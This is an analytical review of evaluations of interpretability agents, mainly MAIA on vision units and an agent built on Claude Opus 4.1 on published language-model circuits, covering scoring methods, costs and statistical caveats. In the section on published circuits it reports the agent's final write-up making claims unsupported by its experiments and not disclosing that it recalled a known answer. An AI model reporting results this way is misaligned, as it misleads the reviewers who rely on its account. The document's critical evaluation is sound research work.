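An average also doesn't reveal how many descriptions are right. The 7.10 could come from 30 fairly good descriptions, or from 15 excellent ones and 15 bad ones. *CoSy* (2024), another test that uses generated images, has two measures that help with this. One scales the difference by how much the unit's activation normally varies:

$$\frac{\text{mean on matching images} - \text{mean on control images}}{\text{standard deviation on control images}}$$

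The other measure is the probability that an image matching the description activates the unit more than a control image does, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A reviewer could use both measures for each unit to see which descriptions had failed.

A description that is too broad can easily pass the predictive test. Prompts written from the description "bow ties" will mostly produce pictures of people wearing them, and no step of the procedure requires a picture of a bow tie without a person, so the test can't reveal that a unit also needs the chin. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) later reran MAIA with GPT-4o as its backbone and scored its descriptions on images that don't depend on prompts.

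### How much the tools contributed

Rott Shaham and colleagues also varied MAIA's tools, using the quarter of units that the experts had described. These are the average activations on matching images:

| Network | Real photographs only | With Stable Diffusion v1.5 | With DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 | 3.56 | 4.64 |
| DINO | 1.48 | 1.98 | 1.88 |
| CLIP | 2.34 | 3.62 | 4.34 |

MAIA did as well on ResNet with only the 15 top photographs as it did with Stable Diffusion, but on CLIP it did much better with generated images. How much an agent's own experiments help seems to vary with the network, so a reviewer can't assume that a description is better because the agent tested it.

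The gains from DALL-E 3 may partly come from the test itself, because the team also uses DALL-E 3 to generate the images on which it scores the descriptions. An agent that experiments with DALL-E 3 learns what makes a DALL-E 3 image activate the unit, and this could raise its score without improving its understanding of how the unit responds to photographs. The team attributes the gains to the quality of the tool, which is also plausible. Scoring the same descriptions on images from a third generator would help separate the two explanations.

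### A test with people and real photographs

In an additional experiment, crowd workers used the descriptions to make predictions. Each participant read a description of a unit and had to pick which of four sets of four photographs strongly activated it. The other three sets were random, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Ten people did this for each of 25 units per network.

| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
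|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| CLIP | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| DINO | 48% | 67% | 81% |

The experts ranked first and MAIA second on every network, although the margins of error for MAIA and MILAN overlap on CLIP. This is better evidence for MAIA than the generated images provide, because people applied the descriptions to real photographs. However, the photographs come from the same 50,000 that MAIA's exemplar function searches, so MAIA may have already seen some of the strongly activating ones. The wrong answers are also easy to rule out. For the bow-tie unit, the description "people in formal clothes" would identify the right set about as well as "bow ties" would, because random photographs contain few of either.

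These participants had to assume that the description was correct. The experiment therefore measured how useful descriptions are to people who trust them, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether to trust them.

### Synthetic neurons and the closer of two descriptions

To check MAIA's descriptions against known answers, the team built 85 synthetic neurons. Each uses one program to find objects that match a text phrase and another to outline them in the picture. The neuron's activation is the first program's confidence that the object is there. About half respond to one concept, such as stripes or a tail. Others respond to either of two unrelated concepts, such as fire or fur, and the rest respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. The team took the concepts from the human annotations used to train MILAN.

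MAIA and MILAN described all 85 neurons, and the experts described a quarter of them. Crowd workers then saw a neuron's true concept and two descriptions, and picked the description that matched the concept better. Ten people judged each pair. For a neuron that responds to tails, one pair was "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals".

- They preferred MAIA to MILAN 73% of the time.
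- They preferred MAIA to the experts 53% of the time.
- They preferred the experts to MILAN 83% of the time.

The judges' preferences show which of two descriptions is closer to the truth, but both can be wrong. If a neuron responds to a dog only when there is a leash, and the two descriptions are "dogs" and "green fields", every judge will choose "dogs", and it will count as a win even though it omits the leash. FIND's agent missed exceptions in the same way. The team could have asked each judge whether a description was right. That would have given the rate of correct descriptions on units with known answers, which can't be calculated from the 73%.

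The comparison with the experts does not show that MAIA did better. Rott Shaham and colleagues report a 95% margin of 0.001 around the 0.53 and conclude that the judges slightly preferred MAIA. But a quarter of the 85 neurons is about 21, and ten judges for each makes roughly 210 judgements. The margin on 210 independent judgements is about 0.07, so 0.53 can't be distinguished from an even split. MAIA still did about as well as the experts on these neurons, which is a good result for an agent.

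The neurons are also easier to describe than most real units. Each responds to something with a short name, because the team kept only concepts that the object-finding program could detect reliably. The team says it couldn't build edge detectors, or units that respond to the spoke-like pattern shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels. Any description of such units in words is likely to be too narrow.

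### Dog breeds and backgrounds

In the last test, MAIA had to make decisions that affect how well a classifier works. The team trained a small network, ResNet-18, on generated pictures of Labradors, corgis, bulldogs and dachshunds. Each breed appears with one kind of background in the training pictures, but the pairings change in the test pictures, so a network that has learned to recognise the background will get them wrong. ResNet-18 got 73.1% of the test pictures right.

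The team first used ℓ1 regularisation to narrow the 512 units in the network's final layer to the 50 most informative. This method fits a classifier while penalising the size of its weights, which shrinks most of them to zero and removes the corresponding units. MAIA then experimented on each of the 50 and kept the 22 it judged to respond to a single breed regardless of background. The team fitted a simple classifier to those 22 units, using the original pictures with their misleading backgrounds, and compared the result with those from other ways of choosing units.

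| How the units were chosen | Units | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All units, original network | 512 | 0.731 |
| ℓ1 | 50 | 0.779 |
| At random from those 50 (average of 100 draws) | 22 | 0.705 |
| ℓ1 | 22 | 0.757 |
| MILAN's descriptions | 23 | 0.786 |
| One-shot descriptions by GPT-4V | 23 | 0.690 |
| MAIA's experiments, with GPT-4V | 22 | 0.837 |
| ℓ1, using pictures with balanced backgrounds | 22 | 0.865 |

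MAIA's accuracy came close to that of a method with access to balanced pictures, which MAIA never saw. The comparison with the 22 units chosen using an ℓ1 penalty isn't quite like for like, because the team refitted the classifier without the penalty for MAIA's units but kept the penalised weights for the ℓ1 units. The comparison with one-shot GPT-4V is fairer because the backbone and fitting were the same, and accuracy was almost 15 points higher when the model could run experiments.

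Some of that difference probably comes from what each was asked to do. GPT-4V only described the exemplars, and a person kept the units whose descriptions mentioned dogs, so a unit that responds to corgis on a beach would pass. MAIA's prompt asked directly whether the unit depends on the background, listed the five backgrounds in the data without saying which breed went with which, and told MAIA to reject a unit if unsure. The dataset also suited MAIA's tools. An earlier version of Stable Diffusion had generated all of it, so MAIA could make test images much like the ones the network had learned from.

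Even so, MAIA could skew an accuracy score much less easily than a set of exemplars, because it did not choose the test pictures. If it had kept a unit that tracks sand, the classifier would have relied on that unit and made mistakes whenever a different breed appeared on a beach, however convincing the images in MAIA's log were.

However, the score applies to the 22 units together. Several of them could be bad choices that the others outweigh, and MAIA could have kept a good unit for the wrong reason. The score is also one result from one network, without a margin of error. The team could measure it only because the dataset's designers had already separated the dogs from the backgrounds in the test pictures, and someone would have to do the same for each new pair of things a unit might confuse.

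## An independent test on images the agent did not choose

The dog-breed result is a single score for 22 units. Judging one description requires comparing it with the unit's responses to many images, including ordinary ones that the agent had no reason to look at. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues at the University of California San Diego did this for MAIA and four other methods in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025). They later enlarged the study, renamed it *Beyond Top Activations* and published new figures in 2026.

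### What a test on the top images misses

In the usual human study, people look at the images that activate a unit most and judge whether the description fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, calls this perhaps the most common test. The score is the share of those images that contain the described concept.

The team objects that this measures only recall, meaning how much of the unit's strong response the description covers. A description that is too narrow can pass because the test leaves out weaker responses, and one that is too broad can pass because the test also leaves out images that fit the description but don't activate the unit.

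The correlation score uses every image in a dataset:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

*N* is the number of images, *a* is the unit's activation on an image, and *c* is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The symbols μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of *a* and *c*. The score is 1 if the activation follows the concept exactly, and close to 0 if the concept's presence doesn't help predict the activation.

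The two tests can give very different results. Suppose a unit responds to anything worn at the neck, and such items appear in 500 of 10,000 images. Its activation is about 1 for those 500 images and 0 for the rest, but the 50 images with bow ties score very slightly higher than the other 450. The top 15 exemplars will then all show bow ties.

| Description | Images that fit it | Top 15 that fit | Correlation score |
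|---|---|---|---|
| "things worn at the neck" | The 500 that activate the unit | 15 | 1.00 |
| "bow ties" | 50 of those 500 | 15 | 0.31 |
| "people" | 5,000, including all 500 | 15 | 0.23 |

For "bow ties", the mean activation is 0.05 and the mean of *c* is 0.005. Their standard deviations are 0.218 and 0.0705. The unit is active and a bow tie is present in 0.005 of the images, so

$$\rho = \frac{0.005 - 0.05 \times 0.005}{0.218 \times 0.0705} \approx 0.31$$

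A person who looked only at the exemplars would accept all three descriptions. The correlation score separates the right description from the wrong ones, but it doesn't show why those are wrong, since a description that is too narrow can score about the same as one that is too broad. A description also scores higher if it names the strongest part of the response. If bow ties produced an activation of 2 instead of 1, "bow ties" would score 0.55.

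### Getting enough labels from people

Computing the network's activations for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes little compute, but finding out which images contain the concept is expensive. The team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each task shows a description and 15 images, and the worker selects the images that contain the concept. A task costs 6 cents including fees, or 0.4 cents per image, so having three workers label each of the 50,000 images for one description would cost $600.

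A small random sample takes less work but is often useless, because most concepts are rare. In the bow-tie example, 180 random images would contain about one bow tie, and four times in ten they would contain none, making the score impossible to estimate.

The team therefore used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a phrase, to decide which images to show. An image's chance of selection depends on how far both its activation and its SigLIP estimate are from average, so images that probably contain a bow tie appear far more often. If SigLIP recognised every bow tie in the invented example, about 132 of the 180 images would show one. The team then weighted each image in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which removes the bias from uneven sampling. They also drew a fifth of the sample at random, so that every image had some chance of appearing.

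This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, but the gain depends on how well SigLIP detects the concept. In a simulation reported in *Beyond Top Activations*, 180 images gave an average error of 9% for the 1,059 units whose concepts SigLIP detected almost perfectly, compared with 68% for random sampling. For the 217 units whose concepts SigLIP could barely detect, the error was about 27% with either method. SigLIP may well be just as poor at detecting an unusual concept that an agent discovers by experiment.

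The other problem is that workers make mistakes, about 23% of the time by the team's estimate. When a concept is rare, even a low error rate produces more wrong selections than correct ones. One worker labelling all 10,000 images in the example would correctly select about 38 of the bow ties and wrongly select about 2,290 other images.

A majority vote of three workers would still be wrong about 13% of the time if their errors were independent. The team instead used Bayes' rule to combine the votes with a prior estimate of how likely the concept is to be in the image. With a prior of 5%, three yes votes out of three raise the probability to 66%. Two out of three raise it only to 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present.

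The team can use the same prior for every image or get a separate one for each image from SigLIP. Using SigLIP's priors was more accurate in tests, but they can outweigh the workers' answers. If SigLIP gives an image a 1% chance of containing the concept and all three workers say the concept is there, the final probability is only 27%.

To check the whole procedure, the team took ten units whose concepts are ImageNet categories, which the dataset already labels, and paid nine workers per image to label 600 images for each unit. Based on the results, they chose to use 180 images and three workers per image, at $2.16 per description. The full study of 1,000 descriptions cost $2,160, while reaching the same accuracy with random samples and majority votes would have cost roughly $90,000.

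The 2025 version used 90 images and two workers, and the team reported that the cost fell from $108,000 to $720. They had estimated the workers' error rate at 13%, based on five units with clear concepts such as lizards, but the later test nearly doubled that estimate. The expected error in a single correlation score rose from about 12% to about 20%, even though the new design collects three times as many labels. That is acceptable for comparing methods over 100 units, but a reviewer should treat the score of any one description as approximate.

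### MAIA and four cheaper methods

The study took 100 random units from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 is a larger relative of the dog-breed network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The team ran MAIA with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o instead of GPT-4V because GPT-4o was cheaper and performed better.

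The other methods include CLIP-Dissect, the one-shot method that the developers compared against in their own tests. INVERT picks the best-fitting name from the dataset's categories. Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) uses language models to describe a unit's top images and summarise the results. Linear Explanations normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but the study limited it to one concept to keep the comparison fair.

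The table shows average correlation scores. The last column uses the same prior for every image, so the workers' labels have more influence there than in the other columns.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Average | Average without SigLIP's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.245 | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.081 |
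| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| DnD | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.104 | 0.085 |

MAIA scored just over half as high as Linear Explanations, and came last without SigLIP's prior. Its gap to Linear Explanations is statistically significant on both networks with either prior. Its gap to CLIP-Dissect is less certain, at about three standard errors on ResNet-50 but little more than one on ViT-B/16.

In the first version of the study, the average scores over both priors were 0.1946 for Linear Explanations, 0.1601 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.1245 for MAIA. Averaging the new figures the same way gives 0.163, 0.122 and 0.092. All three scores fell, but their order is the same.

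The study is independent of MAIA's developers, but it includes methods that its own authors helped develop. Oikarinen and Weng developed CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations, which came first and second. They also helped develop DnD, which came last with SigLIP's prior and third of five without it, so the test did not favour everything they made. Linear Explanations may have an advantage because it and the scoring procedure both use SigLIP. Without SigLIP's prior, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is no longer significant on either network, but its lead over MAIA remains significant.

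An automated version of the test, in which SigLIP replaced the workers, included MILAN. On ResNet-50, MAIA scored 0.140 and MILAN 0.092. On ViT-B/16, MAIA scored 0.150 and MILAN 0.019, although MILAN is designed to use a map of responses across the image, which the ViT units don't provide. These scores support the claim by Rott Shaham and colleagues that MAIA improves on MILAN, but they don't support paying for an agent when a cheaper method is available.

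MAIA was much more expensive than the other methods, at about $65 for the 100 ResNet-50 units and $116 for the 100 ViT-B/16 units. These totals include second runs for roughly 10 ResNet-50 units and 20 ViT-B/16 units, because the first run produced no description. The team estimates that MAIA would take about 255 hours on one graphics processor to describe all 2,048 units in the ResNet-50 layer. Linear Explanations would take about an hour and CLIP-Dissect five minutes.

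A description that looks finished but scores close to zero is worse for a reviewer than a missing one, which is easy to notice. The study's averages are low enough that many of MAIA's descriptions must be like this. MAIA averaged 0.099 on ResNet-50, and *Beyond Top Activations* marks descriptions that score 0.10 or below in red in the examples it shows.

### Why MAIA scored low

The team offers two explanations. One is that MAIA and DnD concentrate on the images that activate a unit most, so their descriptions are too specific to cover weaker responses. This fits MAIA's exemplar function and prompt, which both direct it to the strongest responses. The other is that the quality of their descriptions varies more. MAIA's description was the best for some units, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" for one in ResNet-50, but for others it was too specific or missed the concept.

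These explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate either. Linear Explanations, the only method that optimised for the whole range of activations, scored best, but it also differs from MAIA in almost every other way. A more direct test would be to give MAIA exemplars from the whole range and score its descriptions again.

It is also fair to object that the correlation score penalises MAIA for a task it was never given, since it was prompted to find the strongest trigger. But a reviewer who reads "bow ties" will probably still assume that the unit ignores scarves. The developers' test with people and real photographs, in which MAIA did well, also covered only the strongest responses.

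The score is low partly because of the units themselves. One ResNet-50 unit responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept can describe it well. In the automated test, Linear Explanations scored 0.241 on ResNet-50 with one concept and 0.377 with an average of 4.7 concepts. On ViT-B/16, the gain was smaller, from 0.297 with one concept to 0.349 with an average of 1.8 concepts. A few ViT-B/16 units were much easier to describe, including one that responds almost only to Alpine ibex and mountain goats and has a description that scored above 0.5. A score of 0.11 is therefore poor, but even the best available score for a typical unit is well below 1.

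The workers may have put MAIA at a disadvantage. They aren't experts, and the team warns that this may favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge. Deciding whether a photograph contains a beetle is much easier than deciding whether it contains a vibrant green element in nature, and random disagreement pulls a correlation towards zero. MAIA also described at least one unit as "Undetermined Selectivity", which no worker could look for in a picture.

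The workers' agreement was low. Fleiss's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B/16. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 when they labelled images for the ten test units. But noise in the workers' labels can't explain the whole result, because the automated test, which used no workers, ranked the five methods in the same order.

The study also covers only one late layer in each network. The team says the ranking might change in earlier layers, where units respond to simpler patterns. They also think language-model methods might do better on sparse autoencoder features, because each feature tends to track one concept, so its top images are a better guide to everything it responds to.

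Some evidence suggests that correlation scores reflect how useful a description is. The team tested whether descriptions from four methods could be used to find ResNet-50 units that recognise categories from three other datasets. For each category, they chose the unit whose description was closest to the category's name. Linear Explanations found the best units on all three datasets, though on one it beat CLIP-Dissect by only 0.727 to 0.726, where 0.5 is chance. MAIA was not one of the four methods.

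### Whether the ranking held in 2026

Later work gives mixed results for the methods that need less computation and little new evidence about MAIA. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method intermediate between a one-shot description and an agent. It starts with a scoreboard of ten category names, the five best matches for the unit and five random ones. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of the concept, and the unit's average activation on them becomes its score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a more general concept from the top three, and the highest-scoring entry becomes the description. In one run, the method began with "pool table", found that "weightlifting" produced a stronger response, and then tried "physical exercise".

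MAIA can choose which results to record, but LINE's scoreboard keeps every concept with its score, so a reviewer can see the low-scoring concepts as well as the best one. The language model still decides which concepts to try, and the method still looks for the strongest response, so LINE can miss the weaker part of a unit's behaviour much as MAIA does. The final general concept is meant to correct for this.

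The main comparison in LINE includes CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and DnD, but not MAIA or Linear Explanations, so it can't confirm or overturn MAIA's position. It does raise doubts about the order of the three it includes. On 100 units from ResNet-50, at almost the same point in the network as in the San Diego study, the correlations were 0.081 for LINE, 0.066 for DnD, 0.048 for INVERT and 0.033 for CLIP-Dissect. The San Diego team's automated test put the last three in the opposite order, with 0.153 for DnD, 0.187 for INVERT and 0.190 for CLIP-Dissect.

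The two groups calculated the scores differently. Zaigrajew and colleagues correlated activations with SigLIP's similarity between each image and the description, while the San Diego team used an estimate of whether the concept was present. Different random units and small changes to each method may have contributed too. The measure clearly matters. In LINE's own results, CLIP-Dissect beat DnD in all four ResNet comparisons on generated images but lost all four on correlation. Even a statistically significant gap between two methods can therefore depend on how the study computed its scores.

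LINE mentions OpenMAIA, MAIA's open-source successor, only as an example of a more complex design. *AnyBottle*, which uses OpenMAIA, argues for agents on different grounds. It says that matching a concept to phrases in a single pass, as CLIP-Dissect does, takes little compute but is likely to miss counterexamples and the boundaries of the concept, whereas an agent can edit an image to test whether colour or shape matters. MAIA can also edit images, yet it scored below the single-pass method in the San Diego team's test. But *AnyBottle* applies its agent to sparse-autoencoder features, on which the San Diego team expected language models to do better, and it studies only a few dozen of them, so the compute an agent needs is less of a problem.

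The model that runs the agent has also changed. The San Diego team tried three open models as replacements for GPT-4o, including Llama 3.2 11B Vision, and found that they couldn't write working code for MAIA's tools or lost track of the images in a long prompt. AnyBottle's agent runs on an open model with 8 billion parameters. It can complete a run, but that doesn't show whether its descriptions would score higher than MAIA's 0.112, which was obtained with a model from August 2024.

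## How agents that explain language models fared when checked

Crowd workers could score MAIA's descriptions because anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bow tie. Descriptions of language model components are harder to check. Nobody can confirm at a glance that a component "suppresses attention to a repeated name", for example. Haklay and colleagues tried an easier test. They collected six circuits that human researchers had already explained in print, ran an agent on the same components, and measured how often its descriptions agreed with the published ones. The agent appeared competitive, but the team, which includes three of MAIA's developers, gave several reasons why that result could be misleading.

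### An agent on six published circuits

Most of the components in these circuits are attention heads. At each word, a head assigns weights to the earlier words and copies information from those with high weights. The other components are MLP layers, which process one word position at a time. The best-known of the six circuits performs indirect object identification (IOI), the Mary and John task, in a small model called GPT-2. Its published account covers 26 heads, and the team used 18 of them, sorted into six groups. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from that name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name into the answer.

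The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and studied one component at a time, starting from 20 example prompts. One of its functions lists the words a component's output makes more likely, a method called the logit lens. Another returns the weights an attention head gives to earlier words, and a third numbers the words in a prompt so that the agent can specify a position. The fourth is activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another and measures how the model's next-word probabilities change. Only patching tests whether a component affects the answer, so the agent's instructions require it. They also call for the agent to write new prompts.

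The agent made 6,382 tool calls across all its runs. It tested one of the name movers, head 9 in layer 9, fairly thoroughly, trying other verbs ("talked to", "looked at"), swapping the order of the names and adding a third person. The team also shows the agent testing whether a head works for companies as well as people.

The final report says this head finds the person who isn't acting and promotes that person's name as the next word. It supports this with ranges, such as attention weights of "typically 0.7–0.95" and a fall in probability of 0.08 to 0.16 without the head's contribution, but doesn't give the number of prompts behind either. It claims "high accuracy across diverse prompts" without giving an accuracy figure, and it says the head fails on companies but shows no example. It also says the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense". No experiment had tested this, and the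 agent had been instructed to base its conclusions only on results. A reviewer would have to go back to the transcript to check any of these claims.

### Why agreement was weak evidence

The judge, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's descriptions to the published group description that fitted it best. This procedure can't penalise extra claims. The report on the name mover would match the published group even if its claim about companies were false, because the published descriptions don't mention companies.

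Some matches are also easy because there are few groups. In the circuit for comparing years ("The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17"), one published group contains all four MLP layers and the other contains all eight heads. The agent knows which type of component it has, so a rough idea of what each type usually does may be enough to pick the right group. In the circuit for tracking which object is in which box, 40 of the 64 heads belong to a single group. An agent that assigned that group's role to all 64 heads would be right 62.5% of the time.

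Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a one-shot baseline to see how much its experiments contributed. The baseline was also Claude Opus 4.1, but it received the results for 10 of the example prompts and wrote its description in a single pass. For patching, the team drew 10 replacement prompts at random. The baseline did about as well as the agent. Neither matched the human accounts consistently, but both came reasonably close.

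The team still considers the agent's ability to test and revise its hypotheses a key advantage, and argues that a score based only on final descriptions can't reflect it. That criticism is fair, but the advantage remains unproven, since an agent that investigates more carefully should at some point give better answers. The published circuits may be too easy to show the difference. The MAIA results also leave the advantage unproven, because a one-shot method that uses little compute matched or beat the agent on two of the three image networks in its developers' test.

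### What the backbone already knew

The circuits are published online, and Claude Opus 4.1 had learned at least one of them in training. The team asked it to describe the IOI circuit without running experiments or searching the web. In the published excerpt of its answer, it named 16 of the team's 18 heads by layer and head number and put them in the correct groups. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, though less accurately.

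The agent never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the original paper's terms. One exception was the one-shot baseline's description of a head as implementing a "name mover" pattern. The scores on this circuit were imperfect. A reviewer might easily take that as a sign that the agent had worked out its answers rather than recalled them, but a model can know the answer and still fail to reproduce it in full.

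An agent can reach the right explanation without evidence by guessing as well as by memorising. When the team asked Claude about the box-tracking circuit, it said in every run that it didn't know the paper, but it then often sketched an account broadly consistent with the published one. The sketch follows almost directly from the task, because a model that completes "Box Z contains the" has to link objects to boxes, find Box Z again and copy out its object. Anyone who knows roughly how language models work could guess this, and a judge choosing among four group descriptions would often accept the guess.

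To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, the team corrupted the results before the agent saw them. They shuffled each result at random and blended the shuffled version with the real one:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{original result} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled result}$$

The results are genuine when α is 0 and noise when α is 1. On the IOI circuit, the scores of both the agent and the baseline hardly changed until α passed 0.7, then fell substantially. If the agent were only reciting from memory, its score should have barely changed even at high α.

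The team acknowledges that the curve may have a flat part either because the model filled the gaps from memory or because the real pattern was still recoverable. The second explanation is plausible. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on the recipient's name in each of ten prompts. At an α of 0.7, the name keeps a weight of about 0.24, while some random word in each prompt gets about 0.56. The random word has the larger weight in each prompt, but it is a different word each time, and the name recurs in all ten, so a model that compares the prompts can still find the name.

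The fall at high noise shows that the agent used its results, but not that it would have interpreted them correctly without already knowing the answer. An agent that remembers name movers needs only a hint of attention to a name to choose the right description, whereas one that had never read about them would have to work out what the pattern meant. The noise test can't distinguish these cases, and the team ran it only on the IOI circuit.

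### A "previous-token" head that usually attends elsewhere

Sometimes the agent disagreed with the published account with good reason. In a second model, Pythia-160M, earlier researchers had labelled head 6 in layer 2 a previous-token head, which attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 texts from the Pile, a large general text collection, and found that the previous token received the highest weight in only 42% of cases.

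That makes the label doubtful but not absurd. In a long text, a head that picks the previous token in 42% of cases does so far more often than chance, and it may do so more reliably on IOI prompts than on general text. "Sometimes attends to the previous token" would be more accurate, but the scoring did not allow such an answer, so an agent that reported the inconsistency would lose a mark.

The box-tracking circuit has the same problem on a larger scale. The 40 heads in its main group supposedly fetch the correct object. The team tested each head on 500 examples and published the results for each. Only 12 heads attended most strongly to the correct object in at least half the examples. One head did so 90% of the time and another 2% of the time. For one head, the logit lens showed an incorrect object from the prompt as the top prediction 66% of the time. The group as a whole may still do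 what the original paper claims, since heads can share a job, but the description fits many of the individual heads poorly.

Published explanations also change as researchers learn more. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on a type of algebra problem. One team explained the algorithm the networks had learned in 2023, and a second argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete. An agent scored against the 2023 explanation would have lost marks for giving a better one.

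Memory and guessing raise the score and poor labels lower it, so a reviewer who reads that an agent agreed with experts 70% of the time can't tell whether its true accuracy is higher or lower.

### Swapping weights instead of asking experts

Haklay and colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't require published answers. The agent system ends each analysis by grouping components that seem to do the same job. If two heads really do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged.

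A head has one set of weights that determines which words it attends to (called KQ) and another that determines what it copies from them (OV). The team swapped each set separately between every pair of heads, ran 40 examples, and measured how far the model's next-word probabilities moved. The distance between two heads is the average of the two effects:

$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

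JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The team then calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. A head's silhouette is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, where *a* is its average distance to the others in its group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group. The grouping's score is the average silhouette over all heads. The score is close to 1 if the groups are tight and well separated, and negative if heads are typically closer to another group than to their own.

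| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average (best run) | One-shot, average (best run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | -0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | -0.08 (0.21) |
| IOI, Pythia | -0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | -0.18 | 0.16 | -0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | -0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Box tracking | -0.24 | 0.17 | -0.13 (-0.09) | -0.09 (-0.08) |

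The year-comparison circuit is missing, presumably because all its heads belong to one published group and there is nothing to compare them with.

On average, the published groups scored higher than the agent's in all five circuits, and the agent's scored higher than random groups. This supports the human accounts more strongly than agreement would, because the measure doesn't use anyone's opinion. The agent's groups were tighter than the baseline's on two circuits and looser on three, so the extra experiments made no consistent difference here either.

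The measure correlated with agreement on four of the five circuits, most strongly on the one Claude had memorised. It was essentially uncorrelated with agreement on the Pythia circuit, which had the doubtful previous-token head.

The measure scores how the heads are grouped, not what the descriptions say, so two name movers could be grouped correctly under a completely wrong description. Two heads that barely affect the answer will also look alike, because swapping their weights changes little. The team describes the measure as a proof of concept.

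A reviewer who receives a single run cannot tell whether it is typical or unusually good, and the difference can be large. The team analysed each circuit three times and grouped the components five times per analysis, giving 15 groupings per circuit. On the acronym circuit, the agent's average score was -0.02 and its best was 0.30, almost twice the score of the published groups. The team suggests using the measure to choose the most coherent of several runs. That seems sensible, but the report should then mention the discarded runs, because the best of 15 will look better than the agent's usual work.

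### Circuits that no one has published

Another way to keep agents from relying on memorised answers is to test them on purpose-built circuits. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small language models that run short, known programs for tasks such as counting, sorting or flagging spam words. An earlier team had compiled the programs into networks, then retrained the networks so that their weights resemble those of ordinary models. Khan and colleagues annotated each of 163 components with one of five role tags and a sentence on what it does. They left out the two IOI tasks because an agent might remember the answers.

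The HyVE agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis, and writes code to test it by intervening on the component. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times. Two language models scored each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the lower score counted. On a sample of 68 descriptions, these scores agreed well with those of two human judges.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
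|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tag | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Description score (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Description score without the testing stage | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Quality of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The role tag scores overstate how well the agents did, because 72 of the 163 components have the tag "mapper" and an agent that always answered "mapper" would score 0.44. The description scores are more informative. The best backbones scored just under 0.6, which means their average description was only a little better than partly right.

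Agents running on the stronger models usually based their hypotheses on what they had observed. Human raters gave them an average of 1.94 out of 2 for this on a subset of 17 components. They were worse at testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but its code failed about half the time, while Claude's code ran but often tested the wrong thing. In one published case, an agent hypothesised that a component that detects spam words combines information from earlier words. It planned to disturb the component's output at the spam words and look for a drop in performance. Almost any useful component would pass that test, whether or not it combined anything. A reviewer would see a hypothesis, a causal experiment and a positive result, and would have to read the plan closely to notice that the experiment did not test the hypothesis.

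Removing the testing stage lowered description scores by 0.01 to 0.07. Khan and colleagues argue that testing is still necessary before anyone accepts a description as an account of the mechanism. I expect most reviewers would agree, but the small drop also means that a test added by the agent is only a modest reason to trust its description.

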